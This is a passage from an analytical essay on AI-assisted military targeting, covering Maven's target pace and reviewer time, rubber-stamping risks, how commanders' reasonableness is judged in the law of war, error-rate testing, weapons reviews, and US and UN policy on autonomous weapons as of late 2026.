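According to Just Security, US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that about 5,000 targets were attacked in 96 hours and that the Pentagon aims to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour.

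They also write that Grok, xAI's language model, generated 2,000 of the 5,000 targets. According to Just Security, the Pentagon's sworn declaration states only that Grok contributed to the work in Maven behind strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. That contribution could be anything from finding targets to summarising documents.

To estimate review time from these figures, suppose a team has 20 reviewers, the size of the Army cell that used Maven in earlier exercises. Ten are on duty at any moment, each spends a full 12-hour shift reviewing targets, and each target gets one reviewer.

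| Pace | Targets a day | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 on the first day | 1,000 | 14 minutes |
| About 5,000 in 96 hours | 1,250 | 12 minutes |
| 13,000 in 38 days | 342 | 42 minutes |
| Ambition of 1,000 an hour | 24,000 | 36 seconds |

In 14 minutes, a reviewer can probably open a file, look at a recent image and notice a playground, but is unlikely to have time to send a drone for another look. In 36 seconds, a reviewer could do little more than read the label. Giving each target 14 minutes at that pace would require more than 230 reviewers on duty at once.

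The number of reviewers is not public and may have been much larger. Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that Maven had more than 50,000 users. Planners had also prepared many of the targets before the war, so staff could have reviewed them over weeks or months.

Adding analysts would not necessarily give the commander who approves the strikes more time. A commander who personally approved 1,000 targets in a day, without sleeping, would have 86 seconds for each.

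Reviewers have the least time for dynamic targets, which forces find during the fighting instead of choosing in advance. Shanahan said these could go from nomination to approval in "single-digit minutes", and that heavy pressure to find more targets could lead to rubber-stamping. On the same panel, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment asked whether 70 seconds or a couple of minutes was enough for meaningful review. There is no agreed answer, and the time needed surely differs between a tank in open desert and a man with a phone on a roof.

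### Reviewers or ratifiers

Woodcock and Dorsey argue that these systems turn reviewers into ratifiers, who keep the authority to refuse but increasingly confirm recommendations without examining the intelligence behind them. Software gathers the information, ranks the targets and presents the result on one screen, often in fluent language. This makes it harder to tell where a fact came from or how old it is, and the pace leaves less time to ask. Woodcock and Dorsey therefore see delays as useful, because they give people time for doubts and legal questions. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, likewise fears that approval could become "a mere formality".

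The cadets seldom gave way to wrong advice, which is some evidence against this argument. But they had seen the aircraft for themselves and had a guide to its features. Reviewers who see only a summary of the intelligence have much less to check the machine's recommendation against.

The Pentagon has not published records of how often reviewers reject Maven's recommendations. Such records would help test the argument but would not settle it, because a 2% rejection rate, for example, could mean either that the software is nearly always right or that reviewers barely check the recommendations.

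Military officials reply that software supports people's judgment. Stanley recalls that analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies while switching between eight unconnected screens. Software can now scan the video and alert them when something appears. Analysts should then be less tired, and can spend the time they save on the hardest cases.

The potential gain is large. Together, the 20 reviewers above have 14,400 minutes of working time a day. If 900 of 1,000 targets are obvious, such as known airfields, and take two minutes each, the reviewers can spend more than two hours on each of the other 100.

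This depends on commanders using the saved time for checking. If they use it to attack ten times as many targets, the hard cases get no more attention than before. Stanley's evidence of success is the number of targets struck and a cut in targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He gives no figures for time spent on hard cases or for mistakes caught.

Someone also has to sort the easy cases from the hard ones correctly. The Minab school would probably have looked like an easy case, because it was a fixed building with a long-standing military label. The military could find such errors, and estimate how common they are, by sending a random sample of apparently easy targets for full review.

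Critics took these concerns to Congress on 16 September 2026, at a hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The five listed witnesses, including Feldstein, came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, and that critics warned targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate it. Authenticating a target means confirming that the building or person is what the record describes. Software can speed up approval, which takes a click, much more easily than it can produce a fresh observation for that check.

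### Designs that make review count

The simplest improvement is to show beside each target when someone last confirmed its use and when the newest image was taken. A reviewer with only a few minutes could then start with the targets with the oldest evidence. Dates alone may not be enough, since commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings about old intelligence on Iranian targets.

In another design, reviewers give their own view before seeing the machine's. The aircraft experiments used this design, and the cadets held to their first answers fairly well. But nobody in those experiments saw the advice first, so the experiments did not measure how much the order helped. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding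 can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

Reviewers take longer to form their own view before seeing the machine's recommendation than to confirm that recommendation, and doing so does not help if they work from the same faulty record as the machine. A military could reserve this kind of review for homes, schools and other sites where a mistake would be worst.

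A second source can correct a faulty record if it is independent. In July 2026, three members of the House introduced a bill that would, for five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, with an exemption for missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). But a non-AI source is not necessarily independent. The old database entry for the Minab school was one, and it would have confirmed the error. A current public map or a new photograph would have been a better check, even if software had read it. A more useful rule would require commanders to check whether the second source could have inherited the first one's mistake.

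Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or unusual outputs to a person for further review. This would direct people's time to those cases, but it would not catch mistakes to which the software assigns high confidence.

Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require tests of how people and machines work together, in realistic settings with civilians present. Such tests could measure *r* directly. Examiners could place known civilian sites among the recommendations and count how many the reviewers reject while working at a wartime pace. Airport security services do something similar by adding images of fake weapons to scans of real bags. Examiners would need to include plenty of lawful targets, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted civilian site.

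## What reasonableness demands of an automated system and its users

Planting civilian sites among the recommended targets can show how many mistakes reviewers let through, but not how many the law allows. The legal test for an attack is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time. Courts developed this test for people who relied mostly on other people's reports, and it is harder to apply when software supplied the information or a weapon selected the target.

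### From honest judgment to reasonable judgment

In October 1944, the German general Lothar Rendulic was retreating through Finnmark, in northern Norway. He expected Soviet troops to pursue him, so he ordered his forces to remove the inhabitants and destroy any houses that could shelter an enemy, but the pursuit did not come. In 1948, in the Hostages case, a US military tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him over the destruction. The judges found that the destruction had probably been unnecessary in hindsight, but that conditions as they appeared to Rendulic allowed him to "honestly conclude" that it was necessary. Lawyers now cite the Rendulic rule for the principle that courts should not judge commanders on facts that emerged later.

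In 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required more than honesty from Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. It asked whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Under this test, a commander cannot escape blame by ignoring available information. One incident was the shelling of a football match in the suburb of Dobrinja. A significant number of soldiers were there, but the judges found that anyone shelling a crowd of about 200, including many children, would expect excessive harm.

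Later practice has mostly kept both ideas. A committee that advised the same tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia proposed judging proportionality as a "reasonable military commander" would. In September 2009, the German colonel Georg Klein called in an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized near Kunduz, and it killed dozens of civilians. An informant had repeatedly told German forces that only insurgents were there. German prosecutors closed their investigation of Klein, and in 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the families' claims for compensation, partly because it found that he had used the sources available to him. If that assurance had come from software, the court would have needed to know what reason he had to trust it.

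### Honest mistakes and criminal intent

Lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake breaches the duty of distinction. On one view, the duty concerns what the target actually is, so bombing a school breaches it even if everyone involved reasonably believed the building was a barracks, although the mistake may excuse them personally. On the other view, which the United States takes, an attacker who reasonably and in good faith believes that a target is lawful has complied with the duty.

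The text of Protocol I partly supports each side. Article 52 limits attacks strictly to military objectives and makes no exception for mistakes. But Article 57 requires attackers only to do everything feasible to verify a target, which suggests that some mistakes are lawful.

The disagreement affects compensation. Under Article 91, a party that violates the Protocol must pay compensation if the case demands it. If a reasonable mistake is not a violation, the victims' families have no claim under that article, though a state may still choose to pay them.

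Automation makes it harder to say what counts as a mistake. Suppose a commander releases 200 autonomous weapons, and tests suggest that each has a 1% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. If the risks are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one weapon will hit one. The commander does not know which weapon it will be, but could hardly call the error unexpected. The same would apply to 200 gunners with a known error rate, but armies seldom measure their gunners' errors so precisely.

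A war crime requires more than a breach. According to Just Security, the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, so even gross negligence, a serious failure to take the care a reasonable person would take, is not enough. The Galić judgment also accepted recklessness, which roughly means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. A commander who knew that a system confused ambulances with troop carriers, and still used it beside a hospital, might be guilty under the Galić standard but not under the Rome Statute. A commander who never read the test report that showed this confusion would probably be only negligent.

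Just Security applies these distinctions to the Minab school, which US forces struck because of an outdated record. On its face, the strike breached distinction because the building was civilian, though on the American view that depends on whether the belief behind the strike was reasonable. Failing to verify the target would be a separate breach of the duty to take precautions, and hard to defend, since the building was fixed and public satellite images showed its new use. Nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known it was a school, so the intent needed for a war crime seemed to be missing. A more realistic charge would be dereliction of duty under US military law, which covers negligence but applies only to uniformed personnel. The analysis predates CNN's July 2026 report that commanders had bypassed warnings about old data. Those warnings strengthen the case for negligence but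 would not establish that anyone meant to attack a school. The UN fact-finding mission later went further than Just Security, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

### Who has to be reasonable

The demand for reasonableness applies most obviously to the person who relies on the system. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), human commanders and combatants must fulfil the duties that govern attacks, and a human always decides to launch the weapon. Users of autonomous weapons do not choose the particular target, so according to a later version of the paper (ICRC, 2026), they must make sure that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active. They must also understand its sensors and target profile, and how darkness, weather or enemy deception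 might affect them. The ICRC compares using a weapon without this knowledge to firing blind.

Decision-support software, which the ICRC paper does not cover, shows the user a specific target. That makes the task easier, but an officer still cannot inspect millions of training images and has to trust someone else's account of where the software works and fails.

Those who tested and fielded the system are better placed to know its error rate. But Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and an engineer who finished work five years before a war did neither. It is also difficult to hold such people criminally liable, since they rarely intend the harm. Some critics therefore argue that autonomous weapons create a gap in responsibility. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller considers the problem significantly overstated and sees no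 significant difference between human soldiers and autonomous weapons in this respect.

Holding the state responsible avoids the search for a guilty individual. In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2023) argues that military AI raises no unique problems for state responsibility, because a commander always authorises the weapon's use and the state answers for the commander. In her view, the difficulty lies instead in the law's older uncertainty about mistakes. She also suggests that if a hypothetical weapon could change its own rules of operation beyond preset limits, it might be fairer to treat it as an agent of the state, much like one of its organs. State responsibility could bring compensation, but it would not punish an officer who ignored a warning.

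Finally, an examiner could judge the output itself by asking whether a reasonable commander with the same data might have reached the same answer. This is useful in testing, but an answer can be sensible even when the system based it on the wrong features. Shaya's radar experiments showed that a network can identify a vehicle correctly by recognising the ground around it, and then fail when the vehicle moves. Heller and the ICRC disagree about much else, but both reject the idea that the machine makes the decision. In Heller's view, it carries out targeting rules that people gave it. Its outputs are therefore better treated as evidence of whether those people were reasonable.

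More than one person can be at fault for the same attack. Suppose testers never tried a weapon in snow and said so in its manual. A commander who uses it in a snowstorm anyway and destroys a tractor has acted unreasonably. If the army had left the warning out of the manual, the fault would lie mainly with those who fielded the weapon. If nobody thought about snow in a country where it falls every winter, the testing was inadequate, even if each tester followed instructions.

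To assign fault, investigators need a record of what the system displayed and what its users knew. US Central Command "did not know" whether it had used AI in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, so nobody could judge whether any reliance on AI had been reasonable.

### How good the system has to be

Heller compares machines with the people they would replace. He argues that bias, emotion and physical limits distort people's decisions, especially in combat, as decades of psychological research have found, but that critics of autonomous weapons imagine a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls negative emotions and acts as intended. He concludes that these weapons will eventually comply with the law better than human soldiers "ever have or ever will". On this approach, a system is good enough if it does at least as well as a competent person in the same role.

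Comparing machines with human soldiers is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that human control prevents mistakes. But if people judge as badly as Heller argues, matching them does little to show that a machine's judgments are reasonable. An attack does not become lawful because an average soldier would have made the same error. The risks can also differ even when the error rates are equal, because soldiers' mistakes vary, while a hundred copies of one program may all misread the same model of ambulance until somebody notices.

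The ICRC compares the system with the best feasible alternative, a test closer to the text of Article 57. It argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot justify skipping a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. Suppose a drone would misidentify two vehicles in a hundred and a helicopter crew only one. If the helicopter is available and would do the job equally well, the attacker may have to use it, even if the drone is better than most crews. The same reasoning can favour machines. In the case of the headquarters with civilian staff inside, Nathan Wood argued that the law might require an attacker to send the armed drone instead of bombing the building.

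The main objection is that "feasible" takes military considerations into account, so a commander can nearly always say that the helicopter was needed elsewhere. The best available option may also be very bad. If there are only two systems on hand, and one misidentifies a third of the vehicles on a road full of refugees while the other misidentifies half, choosing the better one does not make the attack lawful. The standard therefore also needs a minimum requirement, which the duty of distinction and the presumption in case of doubt are meant to provide.

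A fixed maximum error rate would be clearer, and arms control offers a precedent. A 1996 protocol on mines allows no more than one in 1,000 remotely delivered anti-personnel mines to still work 120 days after being laid. An army can also write a fixed rate into a procurement contract.

A mine's timer works in much the same way in most places, but the rate at which software mistakes vans for troop carriers depends on what the local vans look like. A court also needs a reason for choosing one number over another. In 2011, the Yugoslavia tribunal judged the shelling of the Croatian town of Knin partly by whether shells had landed within 200 metres of a military target. The following year, its appeals judges unanimously rejected the 200-metre limit because the evidence did not support it, and a majority acquitted the two generals convicted at trial.

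Others reject any performance standard for some tasks because they think reasonableness requires human judgment. In *Human/Machine(-Learning) Interactions, Human Agency and the International Humanitarian Law Proportionality Standard* (2023), Woodcock argues that software that advises whether an attack is proportionate is not fit for purpose, because the way it produces answers differs substantively from the legal reasoning the rule requires. On this view, even a recommendation that looks correct would not be a proportionality assessment. She also warns that software that only supplies intelligence can shape a commander's reasoning through its errors, biases and opacity. The ICRC takes a similar view of judging whether a civilian is participating directly in hostilities. Someone who steals weapons from a base may be a thief or may be helping the enemy, and the ICRC argues that no numerical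 value in a target profile can determine which.

The strongest objection is that this approach could reject a system that would spare more civilians. Human reasoning doesn't guarantee a consistent result either, since experts disagree widely about what harm is excessive. Woodcock's argument is still persuasive for judging excessive harm, because there is no agreed answer to score a machine against. The argument is much weaker for recognising a warship, which a machine can get right or wrong whatever its method.

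*Algorithmic Fog of War* (Kwik and van Engers, 2021) argues that opaque models, whatever their error rate, make it hard to foresee what a weapon will do and to explain afterwards what it did. Targeting law does not regulate opacity directly, but it requires people to anticipate the effects of attacks, so the paper concludes that using a fully opaque system could be unlawful. It also recognises that a more transparent model may perform worse. If the transparent model misidentifies twice as many vehicles, insisting on it could kill civilians. A commander needs to know when a network is likely to fail, but probably does not need to know how each part of it works.

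Of these proposed standards, the best feasible alternative fits existing law most closely. Tests that compare a system with people can help identify that alternative, but every attack must still meet the legal minimum.

### How many tests it would take

Suppose testers want to show that a system wrongly classes civilian vehicles as military less than once in 1,000 cases. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance that it makes no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately:

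*p* = 3 ÷ *n*

This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate after *n* trials without an error. After 300 such trials, testers can rule out an error rate above about 1%. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, they need about 3,000. They need more if the system makes mistakes:

| Errors in the test | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | About 6,300 |
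| 5 | About 10,500 |

Every trial must involve a civilian vehicle, since testers cannot learn how often the software misclassifies vans by showing it tanks. The trials must also be independent. Three thousand video frames of the same 30 vans may provide little more evidence than 30 trials, which would rule out only error rates above about 10% even if the software made no errors. If testers want the assurance of 3,000 independent trials for each combination of five vehicle types, four kinds of weather and three kinds of terrain, they need 180,000 trials.

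Comparing a machine with people also takes large samples. If analysts misclassify 2% of civilian vehicles and software misclassifies 1%, testers need to give each about 2,300 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The TNO test of vehicle recognition used roughly 900 images, none of which showed civilian vehicles.

The calculation also assumes that the trials represent the conditions of actual use, which they rarely do. Armies test on their own ranges with the vehicles and actors available, and they may not know which city they will fight in next. Civilians in a war drive damaged cars, travel at odd hours and load trucks with furniture. Enemies study the system and change their appearance to defeat it. The ICRC notes that hacking, spoofing and other countermeasures make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

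Even after thousands of successful trials, a system's error rate can rise sharply if a small share of the cases it meets are unfamiliar. Suppose a system misclassifies one in 1,000 vehicles of the kinds included in its tests, and 5% of other vehicles. If one vehicle in ten in the next war is of a kind the tests left out, the overall error rate will be 0.59%, almost six times the rate in the tests.

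An army could reduce this problem by running the system during a conflict without acting on its output, and later checking what it had identified. This would test the system in the war in which it would be used. But somebody would have to find out what each vehicle really was, and the enemy could still adapt once the system began to select targets.

### What a weapons review can do

Article 36 of Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". They must review it when they study, develop, acquire or adopt it, which lets lawyers ask for test results before a commander has to rely on them.

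According to the ICRC, reviewers must be satisfied that an autonomous weapon would be lawful in its normal or expected use. To judge this, they must be able to understand, predict and explain its behaviour. The review can attach conditions, such as use only at sea or only against radar transmitters. States must carry out a new review if machine learning changes how the system selects or attacks targets. A weapon that keeps learning in the field could therefore need a new review every time its behaviour changed significantly.

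A review cannot establish that a particular attack will be lawful, because the reviewers don't know who will be near the target years later. Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews or let outsiders check them. States also disagree about what limits existing law places on autonomous weapons, so one competent reviewer could approve a weapon that another rejects. The ICRC therefore considers reviews essential but no substitute for agreed international limits.

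It is also unclear how far the duty covers software that only advises people. A targeting program can influence who dies as much as the choice of bomb does. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system, and updating regulations to match. If states adopted that definition for their legal reviews too, lawyers would have to examine such software before an army could use it.

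### The rules in late 2026

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which dates from 2012, sets out US policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023, and ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) quotes an official who called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" over when to apply force. It calls for realistic testing but sets no maximum error rate.

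DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme, notes that some autonomous weapons are exempt from the directive's senior reviews. The rest need approval before development and again before fielding, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration, according to AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents.

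This policy may soon change. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version appears to have been published. People do not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions.

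The ICRC wants a treaty that goes well beyond the American directive. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. An autonomous weapon programmed to attack such buses could easily strike at the wrong time. The ICRC would also limit how long, where and on what scale people use these weapons, and allow them only where no civilians are present.

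Banning autonomous weapons that target people would avoid most of the difficulty of recognising surrender and direct participation, but it would not protect a driver whose lorry a weapon mistakes for a troop carrier. Defenders of autonomous weapons can object that a ban would rule out a future system that recognised surrender better than frightened soldiers do. The ICRC replies that it finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which weapons that target people would not pose a significant risk of violations. It also warns that such weapons could spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

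States have discussed these proposals under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. By July 2026, an expert group had drafted elements of possible rules. The draft would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and it would require human judgment and control, testing in realistic and varied conditions, and "adequately predictable and reliable" target selection. The word "adequately" leaves most of the dispute about performance standards unresolved. The ICRC regretted that the draft no longer restricted targets to objects that are military by nature and did not ban targeting people, but it considered the text good enough to start negotiations.

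A conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, but without a commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal negotiations. Decisions under the convention require consensus, and *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the proposal. Activists also blamed the United States. Autonomous weapons will probably remain subject to the general law of armed conflict and each state's own policies for at least two more years.

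### Whether technology changes what is feasible

Since "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, better technology can make the duty more demanding. Few commanders in 1991 could have checked every target against a recent satellite image. A commander whose software can do so in seconds has much less excuse for relying on an old record. Maven's new warnings about possible civilian buildings also make the duty more demanding, provided they are reliable enough to be worth checking.

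Because the test depends on what each attacker can do, it places a heavier burden on well-equipped armies, which may seem unfair to them. The law does not require a militia to use satellites it does not have. A more serious problem is that an army might avoid gathering information that would restrict it. Austria's declaration might excuse such an army, because it refers to information "actually available" to the commander. Belgium's declaration would require the army to explain why it did not look.

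Fast systems could instead lower the standard of reasonableness. If every headquarters approves targets in 36 seconds, a commander who does the same may look reasonable. Woodcock and Dorsey's concern about losing the delays in which people raise doubts applies here too, because staff who have never worked at a slower pace may not notice that loss.

The ICRC's argument about alternatives is a strong answer to this. If a weapon is too fast for anyone to intervene, the attacker may have to use a slower one that allows intervention. The argument has less force when the enemy sets the pace, as when a ship's crew has seconds to stop a missile. But planners who choose to attack 1,000 buildings on the first day of a war could attack 500 instead and leave more time to review each one.

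An American court faced a similar problem in a 1932 civil case, the *T.J. Hooper*. Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Their owners pointed out that most tugs did not carry them. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. The case does not bind anyone interpreting the law of war, but its reasoning would apply to a military that skipped an easy check because every other military skipped it too.
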